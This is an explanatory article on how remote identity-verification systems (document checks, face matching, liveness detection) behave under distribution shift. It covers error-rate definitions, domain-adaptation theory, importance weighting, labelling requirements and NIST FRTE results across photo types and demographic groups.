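# How identity-verification models hold up when people, devices and conditions change

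## What identity verification does and what can shift

Identity verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Online, a bank or government office usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Software checks the document, compares its photo with the selfie, and tests whether a live person was in front of the camera. The face comparison is one-to-one, unlike a database search for an unknown person. Two photos of the same face are never identical, because light, expression, head position and camera noise vary. The system therefore has to judge how similar the faces are, rather than look for an exact match as it would with a password, and it makes some errors.

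That rate applies to particular people, cameras and rooms. Developers tune their models on one collection of images, but operators then use them on applicants who look different and have newer phones. Developers rarely train on data from the place where the system will be used, according to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. Operators need to know how much errors increase under such a shift and what they can do about it.

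### One remote check from start to finish

Suppose Maria Lopez opens a bank account from her kitchen, using a driving licence and a phone. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "remote unattended" proofing, meaning that no staff take part and the provider controls neither the place nor the device. An airport gate uses the same camera and lamps for every traveller, whereas the phone and the room change with each bank applicant.

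The app first asks her to photograph the licence. Software checks that the card has the right format for its type, complete and accurate fields, its security features and no sign of tampering. The software must also compare the data in any barcode or machine-readable zone with the printed text, under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*. Those rules also require live capture, meaning that she must photograph a physical card during the session rather than upload an old file. A source such as a state motor-vehicle department then checks her name and date of birth. An expired licence may still pass, because NIST lets each provider set its own policy on expired documents, and that policy limits how old the photograph used in the comparison can be.

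Next the software crops the portrait from the card to use as the reference image. This is a photo of a small printed photo, and anti-counterfeiting marks may run across the card. The selfie is the probe image, which is compared with the reference. Many apps take it automatically once they detect a face that is centred and large enough, and ask for another try if the picture is poor. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes a "capture envelope" within which recognition should work, defined by limits on conditions such as pose, lighting, expression, blur, resolution and occlusion. His example for pose allows about eight degrees of sideways tilt and five degrees of turning or nodding, which a person holding a phone at arm's length can easily exceed.

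The system must establish that a selfie shows a living person before it can rely on a face comparison. A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive the system by showing the camera a print, screen, mask or other artefact. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, looks for such artefacts. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active PAD, which requires the user to blink or move their head on request, from passive PAD, which analyses images or video that the app has already captured.

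Two other attacks bypass this check. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds a forged image or video into the channel between the camera and the server, without presenting any artefact to the camera. A morphing attack uses a manipulated photo in the document itself. An accomplice applies for a passport with a portrait that blends their face with the fraudster's, the authority issues a real passport, and both people can then resemble the photo on it.

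The face comparison has three parts in the National Academies' account. A detector finds the face, and may rotate it and shrink it, typically to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide. A neural network turns those pixels into a list of numbers, the embedding (also called a template). A comparator takes the embedding of the reference and that of the probe and produces one number, the similarity score. The comparator is often a short piece of code. If $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings, a common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

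$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The hard part comes before the embeddings are compared. A network must produce nearby embeddings for two photos of Maria Lopez taken nine years apart, and distant embeddings for photos of Maria and her cousin.

Each developer uses its own scale for scores, and a score of 0.9 does not mean that the match is 90% certain. Grother shows two recent algorithms comparing the same pair of photographs of John Lennon. One returned 6803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both were strong matches on their own scales. The threshold $T$ gives a score its meaning. The system declares a match when the score $s \geq T$, and the system's owner chooses $T$, often on the vendor's advice. A low score is weaker evidence of a different person than it looks, since a bad photo can also produce one.

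If the document, the PAD result and the score all pass, Maria gets her account. If not, she may get another try, or a person may review her case. NIST recommends that providers offer "trusted referees", trained staff who can look at the document and the face and make a decision based on risk. A rejection by the software is not always final, but it delays applicants, and some will give up.

### The error rates

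Each component can fail in two directions, by turning away something genuine or by letting through something false.

| Component | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold |
| Face comparison | False match rate (FMR) | Share of different-person comparisons that score at or above it |
| PAD | Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that PAD wrongly calls attacks |
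| PAD | Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks that PAD wrongly calls genuine |
| Document validation | Document false rejection rate (DFRR) | Share of genuine documents that the software calls invalid |
| Document validation | Document false acceptance rate (DFAR) | Share of fraudulent documents that it calls valid |

Verification can also fail because the camera takes no usable picture or the software finds no face in it. Anyone who reports an error rate has to state whether it includes these cases, because leaving them out makes the system look more accurate than it is.

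For the face comparison the two rates are functions of the threshold:

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = P(s < T \mid \text{same person}), \qquad \text{FMR}(T) = P(s \geq T \mid \text{different people})$$

As $T$ increases, FNMR rises or stays the same, and FMR falls or stays the same. Suppose five same-person comparisons score 0.55, 0.68, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.90, and five comparisons between strangers score 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.61. With $T = 0.50$, the system accepts every genuine applicant and one stranger. With $T = 0.65$, it rejects that stranger but also rejects the genuine applicant who scored 0.55. No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because one stranger's score (0.61) is higher than one genuine applicant's (0.55).

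NIST requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and an FNMR of 1 in 100 or better. If a million people make one genuine attempt each, a system with an FNMR of 0.15% rejects 1,500 of them, and one with an FNMR of 4% rejects 40,000. The FMR is the chance that a stranger's face passes, averaged over the pairs in a particular test, so it can understate the risk from a fraudster who steals a sibling's licence. Identical twins almost always produce high similarity scores when compared with each other.

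PAD has the same trade-off, since a stricter detector stops more masks but also more legitimate users in bad light. An APCER means little unless the tester names the attack, because a detector might stop every paper print and miss a silicone mask. For remote checks, NIST requires a related figure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, to stay below 7%. That rate covers the whole system, so an attack succeeds only if it gets past PAD and also matches the victim's photo.

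A genuine applicant has to pass every component. Suppose a service has a DFRR of 10% and an FNMR of 1%, the maximums NIST allows, and a BPCER of 3%, a US Department of Homeland Security benchmark that Howard and colleagues use. If the errors were independent, the share of genuine people who pass on the first try would be $0.90 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \approx 0.864$, so nearly 14% would fail at least one check. The errors are probably not independent, because poor lighting can disrupt several steps at once. In the extreme case, where everyone who fails another check also fails the document check, the total would be 10%. These rates are limits, not measurements, but the calculation is a reason not to judge a service by its face matcher alone.

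### Kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a component's input and $y$ the correct answer. For the face comparison, $x$ is a pair of images and $y$ is "same person" or "different people". For PAD, $x$ is an image or a video and $y$ is "genuine" or "attack". Let $P$ be the joint distribution of $x$ and $y in the development data, and $Q$ their joint distribution in use. Any such distribution can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes from $P$ to $Q$.

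In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking each input to its correct answer stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines it as $P(x) \neq Q(x)$ with $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$. For example, a phone maker might release a camera that smooths skin and brightens shadows. The new selfies would look unlike anything in the tuning data, but the correct answer for any given pair of images would stay the same.

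Prior shift is a change in the proportions of the classes, where $P(y) \neq Q(y)$ but $P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$. Suppose a gang starts using a batch of stolen licences, with printed photos of a kind the PAD developers already knew, and attacks rise from one session in 1,000 to one in 50. Attacks and genuine sessions each look the same as before, so APCER and BPCER stay the same, but twenty times as many attacks get past PAD for the same number of sessions.

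Concept shift changes the relationship between inputs and labels, $P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$, while in the pure case the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which certain patchy patterns in chest X-rays that had counted as bacterial pneumonia might count as COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. In identity verification, a new document design can cause the same kind of shift. Suppose an issuing authority moves the hologram on its licence from the right edge to the left. A card with no hologram on the right, previously a forgery, may now be the latest edition, and a model that still relies on the old position will reject genuine cards with high scores for "forged".

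Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. The new licence also has new colours and a new layout, which adds covariate shift to the concept shift. The distinction between covariate and prior shift is also thin. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) attributes it mostly to an assumption about whether the input produces the label or the label produces the input. In PAD, the label produces the input, since somebody holds up a mask and the camera then captures it. For problems of this type, the medical survey counts a change in $P(x \mid y)$ as concept shift, which would make the new phone camera an example of concept shift. A simpler test for operators is whether a careful person who saw the new images would still give the same answers as before. If so, the rule has held and only the inputs have changed.

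*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) calls all these data differences "domain shift". It also describes "institutional shift", a difference in how organisations use the software and the human fallback, which can occur even when the images are the same. Two organisations can run identical software on identical photos and get different results because one follows the vendor's recommended threshold and the other uses none, or because staff in one trust the output and staff in the other ignore it.

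### Where a shift enters

A face comparison has two inputs, a reference image and a probe image, and either can change without the other. The reference may be a portrait from a licence issued nine years ago, before the applicant lost weight and grew a beard. The probe may come from a phone that went on sale last month. An operator who watches only for new phones will miss the slow effect that accepting expired documents has on the reference images.

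A shift can also affect only one component. A redesigned passport affects document validation first, and might not affect the face matcher if the portrait keeps its size and print quality. Low light may cause PAD errors in sessions where the matcher still works. Vendors also cause shifts when they update their software. For example, a new face detector that crops more tightly changes the pixels the next network receives, even if the users are the same. Ho and colleagues therefore want vendors to document each change to a model or its training data and treat it as a new release, which might prompt users to certify the system again.

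Some shifts are deliberate because fraudsters, unlike cameras and ageing faces, react to the threshold. Once presentation attack detection (PAD) can stop paper prints, they have a strong incentive to switch to masks, screens or injected video. NIST notes that generative AI tools for forging faces and documents are increasingly effective and easy to get. Fraudsters also repeat methods that work, so the type and number of attacks tend to change together. Last year's attack data is therefore a weaker guide than last year's data on genuine users.

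### Three ways of testing

Howard and colleagues sort tests of biometric systems into technology, scenario and operational tests. They differ in what the tester holds fixed.

In a technology test, the tester runs each algorithm on the same stored collection of images, in which the identities or attacks are known. Because the images don't change, any difference in error between two versions of a model comes from the model. The test is inexpensive, and anyone with the collection can repeat it. However, it can't show what happens when users misread an instruction or try again in better light. Developers may also have trained their models on public collections, so serious evaluations keep their images secret.

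In a scenario test, volunteers use the system in a simulated setting. The tester knows who each volunteer is and controls the room, lighting, devices and procedure, but not how the volunteers behave. The tester can change one condition, such as the light, and keep the others fixed, which is about as close as this field gets to a controlled experiment on real use. Scenario tests cost more, and no run can be repeated exactly because each one produces new images. Volunteers also have less at stake than someone who needs the account.

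An operational test measures a live system with real applicants, phones and fraud, and controls little beyond the software version and the threshold. When the system rejects a selfie, the operator often cannot tell whether it came from an impostor or from a genuine customer in a dark room. An impostor who is accepted goes unnoticed until somebody complains. Calculating the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) requires knowing which applicants were genuine, so live records usually provide rejection rates and fraud reports instead.

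Measured error depends strongly on capture conditions, so applying an error rate from one kind of test to another requires justification. NIST requires providers to assess their biometric technology in conditions substantially similar to actual operation, including the people who will use it and the devices they are likely to use.

### Recalibration and retraining

An operator who finds that errors have risen can recalibrate the system or retrain the model. Recalibration means moving the threshold or rescaling the model's scores without changing the network's weights. Retraining means changing the weights with new data, which can range from lightly fine-tuning an existing network to training one from scratch.

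Suppose a new camera lowers all the toy scores from earlier by 0.20, for both genuine applicants and strangers. Moving $T$ from 0.65 to 0.45 restores the old results exactly. Now suppose it lowers only the genuine scores, to 0.35, 0.48, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.70. At the old threshold, four of the five genuine applicants fail. Moving $T$ to 0.45 reduces that to one, but lets in two of the five strangers, up from none. The two groups' scores now overlap, so no single threshold can separate them. Rescaling all scores the same way cannot separate them either, because it keeps them in the same order. Rescaling by phone model might do somewhat better, if the operator knows which phone took each picture.

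Retraining can in principle separate the groups again, because a new network may extract information the old one missed. But embeddings from the old network generally can't be compared with those from the new one, so the operator may need to replace any stored ones. The new scores will also have their own distribution, so the old threshold will no longer give the same FMR and someone will have to choose a new one.

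## What theory predicts when the data change

The example with five scores of each kind showed whether each error rate rises or falls after a shift. The size of the change depends on how many comparisons score close to the threshold, which is easy to calculate in a simple model.

### A worked model of the scores

Suppose that comparisons between different people give scores on a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Same-person comparisons follow another normal curve, with mean 7 and standard deviation 1. The FMR is then the area under the different-person curve from the threshold upwards, and the FNMR is the area under the same-person curve below it. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, then

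$$\text{FMR}(T) = 1 - \Phi(T), \qquad \text{FNMR}(T) = \Phi(T - 7)$$

A threshold of 3.72 gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the most that NIST allows, and an FNMR of about 0.05%. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any product. The threshold stays at 3.72 throughout the table.

| Change | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Poor light lowers the same-person mean by 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
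| A population's different-person mean is 0.5 higher | 6.4 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Both of a population's means are 0.5 higher | 6.4 in 10,000 | 0.008% |

Poor light multiplies the FNMR by about 22 and takes it past NIST's limit of 1%. The increase is this large because the threshold cuts each curve in its thin tail, where a small shift changes the area by a large factor, even though the two curves are still far apart. An average over all applicants can hide the problem. If one applicant in ten has poor light, the overall FNMR is about 0.16%, well below the limit, but those applicants get about 70% of the false rejections.

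Researchers have measured a difference like the one in the last row. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared the scores of African-American and Caucasian groups on several matchers. On every matcher, the African-American group had higher scores both when the two images showed the same person and when they showed different people. At a shared threshold, this generally means more false matches and fewer false rejections. An operator who looked only at complaints from rejected customers would think the system worked better for that group.

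Real scores don't follow normal curves, least of all in the tails. One reason is that some strangers look alike. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022) reports that scores for lookalike pairs have longer tails, with some very high values. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured how far the tail extends for one recent network. For people who were not in its training data, the median different-person score was 0.001 and the 99th percentile was 0.108. A normal curve fitted to those two values would put the one-in-a-million score at about 0.22, but the measured score was 0.5265. An operator who used the fitted curve to set the threshold at 0.22 would get more than ten times as many false matches as intended.

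The same measurements show that two populations can have nearly identical different-person scores in all but the highest 0.1% of comparisons and still need very different thresholds. Up to the 99.9th percentile, scores for people in the training data were within 0.001 of those for new people. But the score exceeded in only one in a million comparisons was 0.3055 for people in the training data and 0.5265 for new people.

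### When attacks become rarer or more common

Prior shift, such as a rise in attacks, leaves APCER and BPCER alone, but it changes what a rejection tells the operator. Take a presentation attack detector that misses 5% of attacks (its APCER) and rejects 3% of genuine sessions (its BPCER). If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are attacks, the share of attacks among rejections is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\pi\,(1 - \text{APCER})}{\pi\,(1 - \text{APCER}) + (1 - \pi)\,\text{BPCER}}$$

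Suppose 1% of 100,000 attempts are attacks. The detector rejects 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 2,970 of the 99,000 genuine sessions, so attacks make up about 24% of the rejected sessions a staff reviewer would see. If only 0.1% of attempts are attacks, the detector rejects 95 attacks and 2,997 genuine sessions, and the share drops to about 3%.

The overall rejection rate is 3.9% with the higher attack rate and 3.1% with the lower. The difference is small because most rejected people are genuine in both cases, so a tenfold rise in fraud could look like an ordinary fluctuation on a chart of rejections.

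### A bound on the error in use

The score model gives exact answers because it fixes every distribution in advance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that needs no such detail. It applies to any model $h$ that gives a yes-or-no answer, chosen from a set of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$, such as all possible weight settings of one network. As before, $P$ is the distribution of the development data and $Q$ the distribution in use. Then

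$$\text{err}_Q(h) \;\leq\; \text{err}_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P, Q) + \lambda$$

The source error, $\text{err}_P(h)$, is the share of wrong answers on development data, which the developer can measure. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares how often two candidate models disagree on inputs from $P$ with how often they disagree on inputs from $Q$. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair of candidates can produce. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of error on $P$ and error on $Q$ that any single candidate achieves.

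The proof compares $h$ with the best joint candidate, $h^*$. In use, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use exceeds their rate in development by at most half the divergence. In development, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of $h$ in use is therefore at most its error in development, plus half the divergence, plus the errors of $h^*$ in development and in use, which sum to $\lambda$.

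The bound can be far above the actual error, as an example from the score model shows. Suppose the candidates are all possible thresholds, half the pairs are same-person pairs, and poor light lowers the same-person mean from 7 to 6. The source error is 0.03%, half the divergence is about 19.1%, and $\lambda$ is about 0.2%, so the bound on the error in use is roughly 19%, while the actual error is 0.57%. The bound is correct but more than thirty times the actual error, because the divergence includes the large movement in the middle of the same-person curve, where no sensible threshold would lie.

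In practice the developer also has to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a divergence of this type from unlabelled images by marking development images 0 and new images 1, then training a classifier to separate them. The divergence ranges from near zero, when the classifier can only guess, to a maximum of 2, when it separates them perfectly. The best possible classifier is usually too hard to compute, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also points out, so developers have to approximate it.

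A new phone might leave a distinctive noise pattern in every picture. If the candidate models are flexible enough to pick it up, half the divergence is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, even if the face matcher ignores the noise and makes no extra errors. Estimating from a finite sample adds a further allowance to the bound. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each side, confidence $1 - \delta$ and a flexibility measure $v$ for the candidates (their VC dimension), it is

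$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v \ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

With a million images from each side and $v = 1{,}000$, which is tiny for a neural network, the allowance alone is about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a modern face network, the bound is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong but hardly useful as a forecast.

The joint error $\lambda$ is the hardest part to check. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring it usually requires at least some labels from the new setting. For the licence with the moved hologram, the joint error is large if the candidate models receive only the right edge of the card as input, because none of them can correctly classify both the old forgeries and the new genuine cards, however much they are trained on the old cards.

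### Reweighting the development data

If poor light is more common in use than in development, an obvious remedy is to give the poorly lit development images more weight. This is importance weighting. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Under covariate shift, where the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

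The equation holds because multiplying by $w$ cancels $P(x)$ and puts $Q(x)$ in its place. Suppose 10% of development images are poorly lit, compared with 50% of images in use. Each poorly lit image then gets a weight of 5, and each well-lit image gets a weight of about 0.56. With the FNMRs from the score model, weighting raises the estimate from 0.16% to the correct 0.59%. Under prior shift, the weight depends only on the class, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of attempts, each attack in the development data gets a weight of 10.

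Weighted estimates become unreliable when the images that matter are rare in the development data. Suppose only 0.1% of development images have poor light and each gets a weight of 500. A set of 10,000 same-person comparisons then has about ten in poor light, and one false rejection among them adds 5 percentage points to the estimated false rejection rate. About nine times in ten, none of them fails and the estimate is near 0.03%. Otherwise it is 5% or more. The estimate is right on average, but it is almost never close to the true rate of 0.59%.

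Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, found the same weakness when they used the weights to train a model. They trained a classifier on development data with a narrower spread than the data in use. When the spread was 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. When it was 0.75 times as wide, the classifier learned fairly quickly. Their guarantee requires the average squared weight to be finite. For two normal distributions, this means the development spread must be more than about 0.71 times the spread in use.

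Developers can dampen the weights by raising them to a power below 1, the approach in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026). A power of one half turns a weight of 500 into about 22. This makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift. In the simulations of *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), the unweighted method could outperform the weighted one even when the researchers knew the true weights. An operator has to estimate the weights from images. Yet much of the existing theory assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out.

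Weighting cannot help with images of a kind that the development data don't contain. An image from a phone that went on sale last month has $P(x) = 0$, so its weight would require division by zero. If half the applicants have the new phone, the weighted average covers only the other half. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the missing condition "sufficient support". When it fails, the developer needs further assumptions to estimate the error in use reliably, however much development data there is.

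### Why unlabelled sessions cannot settle the error rate

A live system collects many new images, but few come with a confirmed answer. Without confirmed answers, even a large number of images is not enough to determine the error rate, as a small example shows.

Suppose a detector rejects every session that shows glare on the face and uses no other cue. In development, attacks were 0.1% of attempts and the detector had the error rates from the earlier example, so it rejected 3,092 sessions in 100,000. In use, it rejects 3,920 in 100,000. The unlabelled data show only the share of sessions with glare, and at least two explanations fit the increase.

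| Per 100,000 sessions in use | Prior shift: more attacks | Covariate shift: more glare |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected sessions | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| Attacks among them | 950 | about 120 |
| Genuine people among them | 2,970 | about 3,800 |
| BPCER | 3.0% | 3.8% |

In the prior-shift column, attacks have risen to 1% of attempts, and each class shows glare as often as before. In the covariate-shift column, more faces show glare, perhaps because of a brighter screen, but the share of attacks among faces with glare has stayed the same. The operator should prepare for a fraud wave if the change is a prior shift and fix the app if it is a covariate shift. Even a million more unlabelled sessions would not distinguish the two, because 3.92% of sessions show glare in both cases.

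Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible rule linking inputs to answers. Their method for estimating accuracy without labels did well on many image benchmarks, but it too must fail under some shifts.

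Assuming covariate shift rules out a change in the rule linking inputs to labels, but that isn't enough to ensure accuracy when the inputs in use are new. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example using a fine grid of points. Development inputs lie on the odd points and all have the label 0, while inputs in use lie on the even points and all have the label 1. No input occurs in both sets, so a single rule can label them all correctly and covariate shift holds. The divergence is tiny because simple threshold models can hardly separate the interleaved sets. Yet the best model for the development data is wrong about nearly every input in use.

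No selfie from a new phone matches an old one pixel for pixel, so covariate shift, the assumption that the rule linking images to correct answers has not changed, is a claim about images that nobody has labelled. *Impossibility Theorems* shows that this assumption does not guarantee success when combined with either a small divergence between the old and new images or a small joint error, which means that some model of the type being trained does well on both. A small divergence and a small joint error are sufficient together, but checking the joint error requires labels.

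If glare and a missing shadow each identified every attack in development but only one still works, unlabelled new images may not show a developer which cue to use. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric version of this problem, in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to tell which cue works.

### What the bounds leave open in practice

An operator usually wants to know how much a specific error rate will rise, such as the FNMR on a particular phone, but the Ben-David bound combines false matches and false non-matches in one figure. If NIST's limit on the FMR is 0.01%, a bound that is loose by one percentage point is off by a hundred times the limit. None of these results predicts whether a new camera will lower same-person scores by 0.1 or by 1, since that depends on the camera and the network. The bounds also treat $Q$ as fixed, although fraudsters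 keep changing it.

Theory is more helpful on how many labels a check needs. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied thresholds that must hold for each class separately. For $K$ classes, an error limit $\alpha$ in each class and confidence $1 - \delta$, their procedure can set a finite threshold for a class only if it has at least

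$$m \geq \frac{\ln(\delta / 2K)}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

independent labelled examples of that class from the new setting. With two classes and 95% confidence, a 1% limit on the FNMR takes 437 same-person comparisons, and an FMR limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 43,800 comparisons between different people. These are minimum numbers, and a threshold set from so few examples may be much stricter or looser than it needs to be. Under their conditions, halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels.

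The different-person comparisons are fairly easy to obtain, because an operator can compare one applicant's selfie with another applicant's document. They are not all independent, however, since someone with a common sort of face may falsely match several strangers. In a public test collection with 15.6 million such comparisons, Dai and colleagues found that only about 2.7 million were effectively independent at an FMR of one in a million. Labelled attacks are harder to obtain. By the same formula, a 5% limit on missed attacks requires only 86 labelled attacks. But if attacks are 0.1% of attempts, staff would have to determine which of some 86,000 randomly chosen sessions were attacks to find that many.

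## Tests on large fixed photo collections

NIST runs the largest public tests of face comparison. Its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) replaced the Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2023, and one track covers one-to-one verification. Every algorithm in that track processes the same stored photos, so NIST can measure how much the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises when a kiosk snapshot replaces a well-lit portrait.

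### How NIST runs the test

A developer sends NIST a sealed program, and NIST runs it on photos that the developer never sees. Grother lists the sealed program and the hidden photos among the benchmark's basic rules. Sealing the program keeps each developer's methods secret from its competitors. Neurotechnology, a participating developer, says developers can submit new algorithms every three months. NIST's summary table shows one algorithm per developer and had 451 entries when Neurotechnology described it.

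*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from US government operations. The images were police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos and pictures taken at border crossings. The mugshots and application portraits mostly follow ID photo standards, but the border pictures don't, because border staff have little time and limited control over the surroundings.

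Because developers' score scales differ, NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm $a$. It finds the lowest one that keeps the FMR at or below a chosen level, here one in a million, and reports the FNMR there:

$$T_a = \min\{T : \text{FMR}_a(T) \leq 10^{-6}\}, \qquad \text{reported rate} = \text{FNMR}_a(T_a)$$

A limit of one in a million requires a collection large enough to provide at least 4.4 million independent comparisons between strangers, according to Han and colleagues' formula.

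The result also depends on the names attached to the photos. Suppose a clerk has filed photos of two men under one name. An algorithm that correctly tells them apart then scores a false non-match. If no sound algorithm could match a share $u$ of the supposed same-person pairs, the measured rate is

$$\text{FNMR}_{\text{measured}} = u + (1-u)\,\text{FNMR}_{\text{true}}$$

Filing two people under one name can inflate the measured false non-match rate (FNMR). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) introduced a mugshot collection with cleaner identity labels, and the measured FNMRs were substantially lower than in earlier reports. Filing one person under two names turns correct matches into apparent false matches. Grother gives this as one reason why some pairs labeled as different people get very high scores.

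### Accuracy by type of photo

Biometric Update's trade-press article *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports the lowest error rates from autumn 2026.

| Photos compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | False rejections per million genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
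| Border and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 2,800 |
| Kiosk and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% | 37,200 |

QazSmartVision.AI and TrueSight Laboratories tie for first at matching visa photos against border photos, and SenseTime ranks first at matching kiosk photos against border photos. The mugshot row allows ten times as many false matches, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

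The last three rows differ in one photo at a time. The lowest FNMR doubles when a second border photo replaces the visa portrait, then rises thirteenfold when a kiosk photo replaces one of the two border photos. The people may also differ, because NIST (2021) says the kiosk images in its search tests came from registered-traveller kiosks, and members of such schemes may not be typical of other travellers.

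The choice among leading algorithms matters much less than the type of photo. On visa against border photos, algorithms from eleven developers have false rejection rates between 0.14% and 0.17%, a difference of 300 false rejections per million, whereas the kiosk row has 35,800 more per million than the visa row. Rankings also change with the image type. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm from ROC, a US vendor, came fourth on mugshots but fourteenth in a category with faces turned at least 45 degrees. An operator who chooses an algorithm by its mugshot ranking may get mediocre performance on people who don't look straight at the camera.

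### What the kiosk figure measures

Kiosk images are hard to match for two reasons, and the 3.72% may reflect both. The first is poor capture, since travellers look at the screen instead of the camera, and the light and angle vary. The second is that some pictures may contain no usable face, or the wrong one. Neurotechnology notes that some border and kiosk images contain more than one face. If a companion stands closer to the lens than the traveller, an algorithm that always picks the largest face will compare the wrong person, and better embeddings will not correct that error.

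If good kiosk pictures were as easy to match as border pictures, with an FNMR of 0.28%, the formula for bad labels implies that about 3.45% of the kiosk pairs would have to be unmatchable for the FNMR to reach 3.72%. That share is high, though not absurd for an unattended machine. The true share appears to be unpublished.

Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) lists a September 2026 result for a first-version algorithm from Sparktex International. It failed to match 0.53% of pairs of kiosk and border photos, about a seventh of SenseTime's rate. At an FMR of one in a million, an algorithm can't accept unmatchable pairs by luck. If the result is right, at most about 0.53% of the pairs could be unmatchable, and SenseTime's algorithm fails on at least 3.2% of the pairs for reasons that a better program can overcome. Sparktex's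 gain might come partly from a better rule for choosing among several faces, in which case it would be weak evidence of better recognition of badly lit or tilted faces.

The Sparktex figure is hard to trust, however, because it is missing from the autumn article, which lists SenseTime as the leader at the same 3.72% as before. The results for pairs of border photos also changed. In September, CloudWalk led with 0.16% and Clearview AI followed with 0.22%, but the autumn article gives 0.28% as the lowest rate and 0.32% for CloudWalk. The two articles may cover different selections of algorithms, since a developer can have several in the evaluation. That could explain CloudWalk's change, but it doesn't obviously explain why Sparktex, a newcomer with a single known entry, disappeared.

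NIST could better separate the two causes by counting the images that all the leading algorithms fail to match and having staff look at a sample. It could also relax the threshold. Pairs that failed because of a slight tilt would start to match, while those with no face or the wrong face would still fail, so the FNMR would level off near the unmatchable share. Until someone publishes such a breakdown, 3.7% is best treated as the failure rate of the whole kiosk process, including its bad pictures. An operator whose app rejects poor selfies before comparison should expect a lower rate, but these data don't show how much lower.

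### One threshold, different populations

Leaderboard results are reported at a false match rate (FMR) fixed for the test as a whole. In practice, an operator sets a single threshold, and the FMR then varies with who is being compared. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that report each group's false rejections at equal FMRs, because this hides how much false matches would differ between groups at a real system's single threshold.

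A chart in Grother's June 2026 talk compares men aged 20 to 35 with other men of the same age, using an algorithm that the vendor Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The threshold is the same for everybody and corresponds to an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

| Both men born in | FMR |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
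| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
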